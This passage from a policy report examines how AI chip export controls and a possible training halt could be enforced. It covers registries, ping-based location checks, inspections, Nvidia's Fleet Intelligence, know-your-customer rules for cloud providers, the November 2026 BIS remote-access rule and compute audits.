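Copied serial numbers are harder to notice. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say the defendants shipped the real servers to China, then put genuine-looking labels and serial numbers on dummies. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. A registry would flag a serial number that appeared in two places, but duplicates would rarely appear because nobody would present the smuggled original for inspection. To detect a copy, inspectors would have to switch the machine on and have the chip sign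 a message with its private key, and even this would fail if someone had extracted the key.

CNAS's draft BIS registry would omit domestic sales, because it covers only transfers with a foreign side. An American front company could buy chips from an American supplier and smuggle them out without creating an entry. BIS can't detect the loss by comparing chipmakers' US sales with the chips in American data centers, because it has no list of those chips. The Future of Life Institute (2024), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, asked BIS to register any large collection of advanced chips in the United States. This would expose a buyer who claimed to be filling a big data center that didn't exist, but smaller purchases could still be smuggled out unnoticed.

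## Checking where the chips are

A registry lists each chip's declared address, but a dishonest owner can keep reporting that address while the chip runs in another country. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Bloomberg uncovered a case in which more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million reached Russia within six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company. To catch a diversion like this, officials have to inspect the chips or measure their location from a distance.

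IAPS advises against relying on GPS to locate AI chips, even though it can be accurate to about 3 metres. A chip's owner can fake the satellite signals with about $200 of equipment, and the real signals may not reach a chip inside a data center. Locations worked out from nearby cell towers, wifi routers or internet addresses are also easy for the owner to manipulate, and these methods usually require adding an antenna to the chip.

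### How ping-based verification works

Ping-based location verification, also called delay-based verification, relies on a limit that no owner can get around: a signal can't travel faster than light. A check has four steps:

1. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key held in its own hardware and sends back the result.
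3. The server stops the timer and checks the signature against the registry, to confirm that the right chip replied.
4. The server converts the delay into a maximum distance.

The number has to be unpredictable, because otherwise the owner could have the chip sign replies in advance and leave them on an ordinary computer near the server.

Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond (ms), and the delay includes the journey in both directions:

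maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in ms ÷ 2

A chip that replies in 5 ms must be within 500 km of the server. It is probably much closer, because cables don't run in straight lines and the network equipment and signing take time. Each millisecond the chip spends on signing adds 100 km to the maximum distance.

For a server in Singapore, the shortest possible round trips over fibre are roughly:

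| Location of the chip | Distance from Singapore | Shortest round trip |
|---|---|---|
| Johor Bahru, Malaysia | 20 km | 0.2 ms |
| Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia | 310 km | 3.1 ms |
| Jakarta, Indonesia | 900 km | 9 ms |
| Southern Hainan, China | 1,970 km | 20 ms |
| Shenzhen, China | 2,600 km | 26 ms |
| Shanghai, China | 3,800 km | 38 ms |

If a chip registered in Singapore replies to a server there in 5 ms, it can't be in Shenzhen, because even a radio signal, travelling at the speed of light, would need about 17 ms for that round trip. But a chip in Kuala Lumpur could also reply in 5 ms, so the reply doesn't prove that the chip is in Singapore.

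An owner can delay a reply to make a chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer. A quick reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is near the server, while a slow one proves very little, because the chip might be in China or the network might be busy. Officials could ping the chip from several servers, and a single fast reply to a well-placed server would be enough to clear it of suspicion.

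According to IAPS, this method could be used to show that a chip is outside a restricted country or to find its location anywhere in the world. The first is easier, and IAPS thinks this capability is probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible. The second still has unsolved problems. IAPS estimates that delay-based methods can locate a chip to within about 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the method and the network.

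Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimates that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is accurate enough to tell Malaysia from China, but under a halt, inspectors would need to know which building a chip was in, and a circle with a radius of 32 km can contain a whole city.

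IAPS estimates that a software-only version of the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, since it would use existing chips and a modest network of servers. By comparison, 6,000 random return requests twice a year would cost about $13 million. Investigating suspicious replies would cost extra with either method.

Developers have already made a prototype that works on the H100. It uses attestation, which lets a chip sign statements about itself with its built-in key. Avellar and Grunewald also expect ping-based checks to use attestation, and they include these checks among the methods that BIS could introduce in about a year.

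### Where pings fall short

Ping-based verification works only if the chip's key stays secret. If smugglers could extract the key, they could copy it to a computer in Singapore that answered every challenge within a few milliseconds, while the chip ran in Shenzhen. Each chip has its own key, so doing this for thousands of chips would be expensive unless a software flaw exposed many keys at once. The method is therefore more convincing against front companies than against a rival state, as are a registry's identity checks.

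Officials also have to trust the servers, because anyone who controlled one could lie about its location or record a false delay. A server close to the chips gives the most precise results, but the chips' owner could tamper with a server in its own building. Under a halt, the United States and China probably wouldn't trust each other's servers, but each could run its own network and ping the same chips. A second network would be a small expense at the price IAPS gives.

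IAPS warns that signals travel faster than expected through dark fibre, which is spare cable that a user can lease and keep free of other traffic. A server that estimated distance from typical internet delays, which are longer than the physical minimum, would therefore underestimate how far away the chip was. A smuggler couldn't exploit this if the server used the maximum possible signal speed instead, so that stricter calculation is better for export enforcement.

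Checking a chip's location is harder near borders. Hanoi is only about 140 km from China, so a server there would need a chip's reply within about 1.4 ms to rule out that the chip is in China. Delays in signing or routing could easily make an honest owner in Hanoi fail the check. Officials would have to accept some uncertainty in northern Vietnam or inspect data centers there more often.

A chip can't answer while it is switched off, and Avellar and Grunewald say the method gives little information about chips in shipping or storage. If smugglers diverted new servers before anyone had plugged them in, officials would see no unusual replies. The first warning would be that the chips hadn't come online when expected.

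US officials have also secretly placed tracking devices in shipments of advanced chips that they thought smugglers were likely to divert, according to a Reuters report cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A hidden tracker can reveal a smuggling route, but it stops being useful once someone separates it from the chips.

The missing Megaspeed chips show how much this gap could matter. Nvidia found some of the company's chips in warehouses, and pings would not have distinguished those from any chips that smugglers had moved to China and kept offline. Pings would have helped locate the chips in use, leaving inspectors with fewer to look for.

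A chip can also stop reporting for innocent reasons. At the replacement rate in the supercomputer study cited earlier, about 250 of the world's roughly 20 million AI chips would fail permanently each day, and a network fault could cut off a whole data center at once. Some owners also keep sensitive machines off the internet. Officials would need a rule for how long a chip could stay silent before its owner had to present it. If the limit were too short, they would spend their time on broken hardware, but a long one would help smugglers.

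For a halt, the largest limitation of pings is that they can't find unregistered chips, which is also true of random return requests. Pings would be more useful for watching declared chips. If 10,000 H100s went offline at a declared site, hourly pings would reveal it long before the chips could complete a training run that broke MIRI's limit, which would take them 1.2 days. Inspectors could then go straight to the site to see whether the chips were still there.

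### Inspections in person

An inspector can settle questions that a ping can't, such as which building a chip is in and whether there are undeclared machines beside it. Avellar and Grunewald describe how a visit by BIS or an accredited auditor could work:

1. Before the visit, the company supplies its export licence, shipping records, a list of serial numbers and a map of the racks. It also names the staff who will meet the inspectors.
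2. On site, the inspectors check the identities of those staff and compare the number of chips with the records.
3. They read the serial numbers of a random sample and look for signs that someone has tampered with the labels.
4. They test that the machines work, and collect photographs and digital evidence.

Avellar and Grunewald give on-site inspections their highest rating for effectiveness but recommend saving them for risky exports because they take a lot of staff time. BIS has few people to spare, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* calls its resources extremely constrained. Private auditors could do more of the inspections, but the United States has no system for accrediting them yet. They would also need to be independent of the companies whose sales depend on a good result.

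Rehman argues that inspections should be random or come at very short notice, as nuclear inspections do, to stop owners from borrowing chips to show inspectors.

### The dummy servers in the Super Micro case

In-person inspections can fail, as in the Super Micro case, where inspectors allegedly saw dummy servers. The 2026 indictment names three men linked to the company, including an executive and another senior employee.

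Avellar and Grunewald conclude from the alleged scheme that inspectors should check the staff they meet against a list of names submitted beforehand, which could have exposed the man posing as a law firm's assistant. They also recommend that inspectors physically test the equipment, because the replicas didn't work.

Ping-based verification would probably have raised an alarm earlier. The dummies had no working chips to answer a challenge, and the real servers were too far away to answer in time. The group could have claimed that the servers were switched off, but each missed check would have made that harder to believe.

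### Checks by video and mail

Inspecting chips by video costs less than sending an auditor to Malaysia. The auditor can watch through cameras installed in the data center or direct an employee who carries a camera from rack to rack. Avellar and Grunewald rate both methods as moderately effective because an owner can stage the scene or use AI to generate a false video feed. Staging would be harder if the auditor chose each rack at the last moment. But the alleged Super Micro dummies would still have looked like real, correctly labeled servers on camera.

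Mail-in checks (the random return requests described earlier) would do better against dummies, because the owner has to produce a real chip. The deadline is their weak point. A 24- or 48-hour limit would rule out ordinary freight from China, but a courier could take a chip from Shenzhen to Singapore on a flight of about four hours. Repeated random requests would make this expensive, but a smuggler who expected only a few a year might take the risk.

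### CSET's comparison of the methods

CSET published the most thorough comparison of these methods in October 2026, in a report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. The researchers assessed physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation, including GPS, methods that use nearby networks, and pings. Tavenner (2026) interviewed Feldgoise about the results in *Should We Track AI Chips?*

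The researchers asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based verification met all four criteria. Every other method fell short on security, and some also failed on verifiability or accuracy. The researchers recommend that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets all four criteria, which at present would mean choosing between inspections and ping-based verification.

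The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling what physical inspections and pings would each cost and how many diverted chips each would be expected to detect. In every scenario, pings were expected to detect at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections.

This is useful evidence for a cheap system of pings, since a result that holds in every scenario is unlikely to depend on the exact price of an inspection. But the evidence is weaker than the number of scenarios suggests, because a simulation can test only the possibilities its designers include, and nobody has yet seen how smugglers would respond to a large ping-based system. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the added cost to smugglers could deter some of them, but that nobody can know how many.

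CSET and Avellar and Grunewald agree on most points but differ over mail-in checks:

| Method | Effectiveness, according to Avellar and Grunewald | Met CSET's four criteria | A likely way to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | High | Yes | Install dummies or borrow chips |
| Video inspection | Medium | No | Stage or fake the footage |
| Mail-in inspection | High | No | Carry the chosen chip back before the deadline |
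| Ping | High | Yes | Extract the chip's key |

The difference may arise because CSET looked for methods secure enough to meet a legal requirement, whereas Avellar and Grunewald count a method as useful if it makes evasion more expensive, even if smugglers can sometimes get around it. By their standard, mail-in checks are still worth having as a second test when pings have raised suspicion about a chip.

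Both groups favour combining pings with inspections. Pings would run continuously, and inspectors would visit when a chip failed to respond or responded too slowly. This suits Feldgoise's aim for export enforcement, which is to find and disrupt large smuggling rings. He thinks preventing all smuggling would be impossible. Officials enforcing a halt could tolerate fewer missed chips, so they would have to inspect declared sites even when every ping looked normal.

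### The dispute over feasibility

Others besides the Semiconductor Industry Association doubt that tracking is feasible. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking can't work at scale because owners install chips inside servers, often in complicated facilities that involve several companies. Interpreting the data would require vast infrastructure and reliable international cooperation.

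This is a reasonable objection to a system that tries to follow every chip's exact movements. Export enforcement only needs to establish that a chip isn't in China, so it doesn't matter how many companies help run the building. IAPS's estimate of less than $1 million also suggests that the infrastructure would be modest, although nobody has tested that estimate on millions of chips.

The same article also points out that a chip in Singapore might be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. A ping can't show which, but pings are still useful because a chip smuggled to Shenzhen is a problem whoever is using it.

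Specialists outside the industry are mostly more optimistic. A short IAPS document drawing on interviews with seven professors says a delay-based system is practical to build. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* says that methods for showing where a chip has been shipped are mature.

In private, Nvidia apparently agreed more with them than with its own trade association. Representative Foster told MIT Technology Review that the company's representatives reacted in private discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) relays the account and notes that it goes further than anything Nvidia had said in public.

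Foster wants the bill to pass, so his memory of a conversation with no written record isn't conclusive. But the prototype and Nvidia's later conduct both support his account. There is more doubt about whether the system would withstand someone determined to cheat than about whether a chip can answer a ping.

### Are location checks a backdoor?

In August 2025, Nvidia argued publicly against kill switches and backdoors (hidden ways into a device) on security grounds. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) quotes the company as saying that its chips "do not and should not have" them. Nvidia argued that such features would give hackers a way to reach the chip and create other weaknesses, and that there was "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor".

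A ping-based check needs neither a secret backdoor, which Nvidia is right to oppose, nor a remote shutdown command, which would be a tempting target. The owner can know that the check exists, and can inspect the software if the developer publishes it. The chip only has to sign a number, and the server gains no control over the chip and learns nothing about its workload. IAPS describes the system as a way for owners to make location claims that others can verify, and says it would not allow invasive monitoring without the owner's cooperation.

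CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, claims that the method protects privacy without enabling government surveillance. This is mostly true of a single ping but overstated for a national system. The server's records would show roughly where each chip was and when it was online, and a government could learn a good deal from millions of those records, so the system's privacy depends on who keeps them and for how long.

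Software that must accept messages from outside also gives attackers something else to exploit. Developers could reduce this risk by keeping the program small, publishing the code and having outsiders test it. Occasional inspections may be better for a bank or government laboratory that keeps its machines off the internet.

Customers may also worry that the rules will change. IAPS discusses chips that would slow down or stop working if a server couldn't verify their location. That would require more than a ping, but a government that already required every chip to respond to its servers would find it easier to demand this too. A law could reassure customers by keeping location checks separate from the ability to slow or disable chips, and by requiring new legislation to combine them.

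### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia announced a monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. Martin reports that the software is open source and is mainly used to show where an owner's chips are around the world, monitor their health and check cryptographically that nobody has tampered with them. It also has some of the features of ping-based verification. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says that it uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are at authorised sites.

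Nvidia says in a press release that once the tool becomes compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States, they will be able to use it to verify the identity and location of their chips during BIS audits. Nvidia will also keep sending people to check customers' sites after delivery.

The tool already covers more than 100,000 data-center chips, according to the same press release. That is far more than a laboratory test, so it is hard to argue that tracking is infeasible. But it is only about 0.5% of the world's AI chips, and Megaspeed alone reportedly imported 136,000.

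Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia gave no date for the requirement and didn't say which chip models it covers or what would happen to a company that refused. The requirement also applies only to neoclouds, so a smuggler posing as an ordinary business might avoid it.

Older hardware is another gap. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia says that the tool supports attestation only on its newest lines, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. That leaves out the H100 and H200, although the H100 prototype suggests that the hardware is not the main obstacle. Nvidia could make the tool much more useful by supporting these chips, because they are restricted and customers already own many of them.

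Officials would get more protection from some of Fleet Intelligence's data than from the rest. Inventory software was one of the methods that failed CSET's security test, and an owner could try to deceive an auditor by altering the reports from its own servers. Signed replies timed by an independent server would be much harder to fake. BIS should ask for those before accepting the tool as proof of location.

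Richard Rudometkin, a vice president at International Computer Concepts, an American company that sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, told Martin that the new export rules were "another hurdle" for honest customers. But he said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if doing so helped it win licence approval. This is only one seller's view, but it suggests that tracking could be easier to accept than a licence system that treats every buyer in a country as a suspect.

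Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that the tool would help to "detect and prevent chip smuggling", according to Mollman. Nvidia had previously claimed less. When Reuters asked about the technology earlier, the company would not say whether it could prevent smuggling, Newsroom America reports.

Huang also told senators that the supply chain was "very complicated", because Nvidia sells chips to other companies that assemble them into computers (PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026)). This fairly explains why Nvidia may not know where a chip is after selling it. It is also a good reason to put the check in the chip, where it would keep working no matter how many companies had owned the server.

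The hearing clarified what Nvidia's own inspections can achieve. Senator Mike Rounds asked why the company had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Mollman reports that Huang replied that Nvidia's staff, when visiting Megaspeed's data centers, got the impression that their hosts "did not want us to look at some of the boxes". Yet when Warren accused him of lying about diversion, Huang said he had believed Megaspeed had not sent chips to China.

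If a customer refuses an inspection, a supplier can stop selling to it, as Nvidia did, but can't force it to let inspectors in. Even BIS would have limited power to inspect a site abroad without the host government's help. Its best option may be to make access a condition of the export licence and to treat any chip that an owner won't show to inspectors as missing.

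## Identifying cloud customers and what they rent

A company that can't import AI chips can still rent them over the internet. The chips might sit in a Malaysian data center, where they would pass every location check, while engineers in Shanghai send them code and receive the results. No chip crosses a border, so this was usually legal until November 2026. BIS had concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion, and reaffirmed in 2014, that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley.

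Since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to export advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips were going to its office in another country, as BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms. A Chinese company in Singapore therefore couldn't buy a rack of H100s without a licence, but it could rent one from a Singaporean owner.

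In a policy statement, BIS (2025) warned that access to chips for training AI models might need a licence if it could support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in China. This did little to restrict ordinary commercial rentals, because the requirement applied only if the provider knew about the forbidden purpose.

Rented chips are in some ways easier to control than exported ones. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) pointed out that nobody can recall an exported chip, whereas a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time and already measures how much each customer uses. They advised against banning Chinese customers altogether, since that could take business from American cloud companies and push China to rely on its own chips. They instead proposed know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which would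 require providers to identify their large customers and those customers' owners.

### The procedure for a provider

Egan and Heim list the checks that a cloud company might carry out, and Avellar and Grunewald describe the accounting in more detail. Combined, their proposals would work roughly like this:

1. **Identify the customer.** The provider collects the company's name, proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and list of directors.
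2. **Find the ultimate owner.** It identifies any parent company, and every person who controls the customer or owns at least 25% of it. It checks the answers against government registries, the Entity List and sanctions lists.
3. **Ask about the purpose.** The customer explains what it will use the chips for and whether it will sublet them.
4. **Measure the capacity.** The provider records how many chips of each type the customer has, and for how long.
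5. **Add up linked accounts.** It combines the totals for customers with the same owner, including those at different sites.
6. **Flag warning signs.** These include unclear funding, large flows of data to a country of concern, and a sudden request for far more chips than the stated project needs.
7. **Report and restrict.** The provider reports high-risk customers to the government, keeps records of whom it accepted or refused, and cuts off customers who fail the checks.

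Egan and Heim suggest warnings when a customer reaches 50% and 80% of the threshold for full checks. If the customer reached the threshold before passing the checks, the provider would end the customer's access.

The fifth step can change the result completely. Suppose three companies in Singapore rent 300, 250 and 300 H100s from the same provider, and all three belong to one Chinese parent. Together they have 850 H100s, or about 13.5 million TPP, which is more than the 12 million allowed without a licence under the new US rule described below. If they use the chips for 60 days (5.2 million seconds) at 40% utilisation, the total is:

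850 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (5.2 × 10^6) ≈ 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP

That would also be enough for a training run above the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. A provider that treated them as three unrelated customers would not notice that together they had crossed the new US threshold, and might not notice that they could exceed the treaty limit.

TPP measures computing capacity at one moment, so it suits a limit on the size of a rental. A limit on training requires FLOP, the total computation over the whole period.

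### What billing records reveal

Cloud companies charge by the hour for each chip, so their bills already contain most of the numbers needed for this calculation. They also know how the chips are connected, because customers usually specify this when they order a cluster. Companies can get this information without reading a customer's code or data.

Cloud providers often can't inspect what their customers are processing. Their contracts promise confidentiality, and some sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to see a customer's data while it is being processed. A provider can ask whether a customer is training a model, but it can't verify the answer from billing records alone. Usage patterns can give some evidence, but of uncertain reliability.

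The records are more useful for showing what a customer can't have done. An H100 running at its full 8-bit speed would need about 1,400 hours to perform 10^22 FLOP, the threshold for monitoring in MIRI's draft. A customer who rented fewer H100-hours than that and had no other chips can't have reached the threshold. Officials could rule out many small customers this way without asking what they used the chips for.

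A high total is less conclusive, because developers also run experiments before and alongside the final training run. Egan and Heim estimate that total compute can be two to four times that of the final run. A customer billed for 2 × 10^24 FLOP may therefore have trained no model with more than 10^24 FLOP.

### How customers could get around the checks

In the United States, banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, and some customers avoid this by spreading their cash across several accounts or days, a practice called structuring. An AI developer could avoid a reporting threshold for cloud computing in the same way, by dividing its work among accounts, affiliates or cloud companies.

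Egan and Heim think the size of frontier projects makes this difficult. A developer that needs thousands of chips usually wants them in one well-connected cluster and has to negotiate with a sales team. Egan and Heim expect most customers to be either far below the threshold or far above it. That seems right for a threshold near the frontier, but it would not be true for a threshold of 16 chips, which many ordinary businesses could rent.

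Splitting work among cloud companies is harder to detect because each company sees only its own bills. Avellar and Grunewald suggest an information-sharing system like the ones banks use to detect fraud. Competing companies might worry about breaking antitrust law if they exchanged customer lists, so Egan and Heim want US officials to publish guidance on what is allowed. They also mention private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the others.

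Shell companies are the other main problem. Egan and Heim hoped that a new US requirement for companies to report their true owners would help, but the Treasury exempted American companies from it in March 2025. Providers now have to do more to identify those owners themselves. Commercial software can search corporate filings for hidden links, though Avellar and Grunewald warn that it may miss a sophisticated buyer if its data is incomplete. They rate enhanced KYC checks as moderately effective.

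They also propose having accredited auditors verify that companies did their KYC checks properly. BIS could automatically compare KYC reports with licences and shipping records, and flag any large buyer without a report. This would catch a seller who skipped the checks, but it wouldn't help much if a buyer deceived a seller who did them honestly.

### From hackers to frontier AI

The US government first planned identity checks for cloud customers to stop foreign hackers from renting servers anonymously. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify who was opening accounts. The department had not yet imposed this requirement when Egan and Heim published their proposal in October 2023.

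One proposal was to add a second tier for AI. All cloud customers would go through light checks, while those using about as much compute as it took to train GPT-4 would face the full procedure. GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million to train, so the second tier would have affected only a handful of developers at the time.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued the same month, brought the two concerns together. The Commerce Department followed in January 2024 with a proposed rule that would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to identify foreign customers and report any who were training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The order provisionally set the threshold for such models at 10^26 FLOP.

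*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim and colleagues, proposed a much larger role for providers. Providers would protect models from theft, keep records, verify what customers told regulators, and restrict access for those who broke the rules. The proposal also covered companies that use their own data centers. Otherwise, a small developer renting chips from Google would face checks that Google could avoid by calling its own training runs "internal".

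The combined scheme never came into force. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had issued a final rule, and the revocation removed the authority for the reports on training. The 2021 order remained, but it dealt with customers' identities rather than AI models.

A reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP would miss many training runs today. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with no more compute than that, which supports Egan and Heim's advice to review the threshold regularly.

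Identity checks have since returned as a condition of export licences. The January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, which opened the way for H200 sales to China, requires the buyer to use "rigorous" know-your-customer (KYC) procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. But the requirement covers only chips sold under those licences, and most of the chips Chinese companies rent are outside China.

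### The November 2026 rule

BIS addressed those rentals directly in a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. According to a BIS press release (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. It is meant to stop companies from getting around chip export limits by using data centers in third countries.

The main provision, section 744.24 of the export regulations, requires a company to get a licence before it exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips to a data center that it knows will provide "significant" computing power to certain customers. These customers are companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or Cuba, and companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places.

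"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. Morrison Foerster says the threshold applies to a single data center or to several "linked" ones, which share resources and balance their workloads as a unified whole. A provider therefore can't avoid it by splitting a Chinese customer's chips between two linked sites. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the capacity that serves these customers from the rest.

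A seller's duty depends on what it knows at the time of the transaction, but, as with other exports, it may not ignore warning signs. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says that data centers, foreign chip factories and exporters must perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for direct or indirect ownership from the listed countries.

The requirement can also apply after the first sale. If a data center bought chips to serve Malaysian banks and later began renting more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese companies, its owner or operator would need a licence for the change. The rule still covers chips installed in a foreign-made server, however small their share of the server's value.

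Data centers that were already providing this much compute to such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence, or they may "face future export restrictions". BIS will decide applications case by case, so this is not a complete ban on renting to Chinese companies. Its effect will depend heavily on how many licences BIS grants.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. BIS reasons that they do not pose the same security threat. The exemption makes the rule less disruptive for companies like online retailers, but a dishonest customer could claim to be running a recommender system and use the same chips to train a language model. An identity check wouldn't reveal the training.

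BIS also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries where advanced chips need an export licence, because it considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip controls.

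The rule closes a gap, as Megaspeed's rentals show. Even if the company had never smuggled a chip, its Chinese customers could have rented hardware they weren't allowed to buy and trained models on it.

Two weaknesses will probably matter most for enforcement. First, a Chinese group might reorganise itself around a parent company in Singapore, since headquarters are easier to move than engineers. Investigators would then have to show that the real parent was still in China. Second, the threshold applies to each data center or linked group, so a customer could rent just under the limit from several unconnected providers. BIS could detect this only if someone combined the providers' records.

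The rule also leaves out data centers in the United States. The licence requirement covers exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, but not chips that an American cloud company buys and installs at home. A Chinese company that rents those chips from abroad therefore seems to fall outside section 744.24, although other restrictions might apply.

### The Remote Access Security Act

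Congress has been working on a more direct solution, the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit authority over remote access to advanced chips when that access creates risks for national security or foreign policy. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the House version, arguing that the cloud gave China "a real tool to sidestep" export controls. The House has passed it, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), and the Senate has a companion bill. The act is not one of the three export-control bills that Senator Scott endorsed for the defense package.

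The Act would still be useful now that the BIS rule is in force. BIS regulates rentals indirectly, by attaching conditions to the movement and use of the chips. Wiley's lawyers note that the rule narrows the agency's old position on cloud computing but does not entirely reverse it, and Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about earlier data center deployments contestable. A clear statute would make the controls harder to challenge in court and could cover rentals inside the United States. It would also be harder for a later administration to abandon than an agency rule.

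### Why 758 chips is a high threshold for a halt

At 15,840 TPP per H100, the BIS threshold equals:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 758 H100s

That is about 47 times the 16 H100s at which a cluster becomes subject to monitoring in MIRI's draft treaty. Using the treaty authors' assumptions of 8-bit training and 50% utilisation, the two clusters compare as follows:

| | 16 H100s (draft treaty) | 758 H100s (BIS rule) |
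|---|---|---|
| Total capacity | About 253,000 TPP | 12,000,000 TPP |
| Time to 10^22 FLOP, where the treaty's monitoring begins | 7.3 days | 3.7 hours |
| Time to 10^24 FLOP, the treaty's limit on training | 2 years | 15 days |
| Time to 3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly DeepSeek V3 | 6 years | 46 days |
| Time to 10^26 FLOP | 200 years | 4.2 years |

The BIS threshold makes sense for preserving an American lead. A Chinese company would need more than four years to reach 10^26 FLOP on 758 H100s, and by then its model would be far out of date. One such cluster would add only about 0.04% to China's compute at the end of 2025, if the estimates given earlier are right.

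The same threshold would be much too high for a halt. A customer could break the training ban in about two weeks without renting enough chips to trigger the rule. BIS could lower the threshold simply by replacing 12,000,000 TPP with about 253,000, but providers would then have to investigate many more customers, most of them harmless.

A limit on capacity also doesn't restrict how long a customer can use the chips. A company that rented 758 H100s for a year could perform about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice the level at which the European Union attaches duties to a model. To enforce a ban on training, officials would need to know the total computation as well as the size of the cluster.

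### Compute provisioning audits

Avellar and Grunewald propose checking those totals with a "compute provisioning audit", meant to establish how much compute a cloud company has supplied to each customer. They designed it for a possible future condition on chip exports, under which foreign cloud companies could sell only a limited amount of compute to non-American customers.

The audit would have four steps:

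1. The provider gathers its billing records and the logs that show which chips it assigned to each customer. Where possible, it adds measurements of utilisation or electricity use.
2. It calculates the FLOP of each job with the usual formula. If it can't measure utilisation, it uses a standard assumption or estimates it from power consumption.
3. It adds up all of a customer's jobs and checks that the chip-hours match the bills.
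4. It reports the totals to BIS or an accredited auditor twice a year, with the records to support them.

Comparing the logs with bills makes it harder to hide a large customer by deleting log entries, because the payments would no longer match. An auditor could also compare the total use across all customers with the number of chips on the register. If an operator had 10,000 H100s in a data center but could account for the use of only 7,000, the auditor would ask what the other 3,000 were doing.

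A provider helping its customer cheat could still falsify both sets of records, or supply free compute and collect the money through another company. Avellar and Grunewald rate the audits as moderately effective and relatively intrusive. Nobody yet uses the audits to enforce export controls, but Avellar and Grunewald think BIS could introduce them within about a year.

Reports every six months would be enough for a cap on sales to Chinese customers, since BIS could refuse more chips to a provider that had exceeded the cap. They would be far too slow for a halt, because a customer with 758 H100s could finish 11 runs of 10^24 FLOP between two reports.

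Running totals with automatic warnings would work better. If a provider received an alert when a customer reached 80% of 10^24 FLOP, it would have about three days to intervene on a cluster of 758 H100s, but less than six hours on a cluster of 10,000. Inspectors would need to approve work on clusters of the larger size before it began.

### Extending the checks to enforce a halt

A halt could reuse much of the KYC procedure, especially the ownership checks and the FLOP calculation. The largest change would be in which customers are checked. The November rule concerns customers from a short list of countries, but a startup in San Francisco could break a training ban as easily as one in Shanghai. Providers would have to identify their domestic customers too, and so would Chinese cloud companies.

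Companies that own their chips would also have to report their own use of them. Egan and Heim suggested this might be desirable, and Heim and colleagues included it in their proposal. It matters because Google, Microsoft and Amazon are both cloud providers and AI developers. Such companies have a much stronger reason to hide their own training runs than a customer's, so outside auditors would have to check the reports on their own use with particular care.

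Cloud companies would probably become more important under MIRI's plan. Once small clusters had moved to shared sites, the site operators would have records on many users who now keep hardware in their own buildings, which would make identity checks easier to apply.

Besides identifying customers and recording how much compute they use, providers would have to collect reports on workloads, because the treaty would allow people to keep using existing models. A hospital might rent 1,000 H100s to run an approved medical system and use more than 10^24 FLOP in a few weeks without training anything.

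A provider could also refuse to start a large training job until the customer showed the inspectors' approval that MIRI's draft requires. It could then compare the chip-hours used with the amount declared and stop the job if it ran well over. This would catch an honest developer's mistake or a crude attempt to exceed the limit. Detecting a customer who claimed to be running an old model while training a new one would require closer examination.

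The reports would also have to be open to both American and Chinese inspectors. Few cloud companies would welcome that, and their largest customers might object even more strongly.

### Objections on privacy and cost

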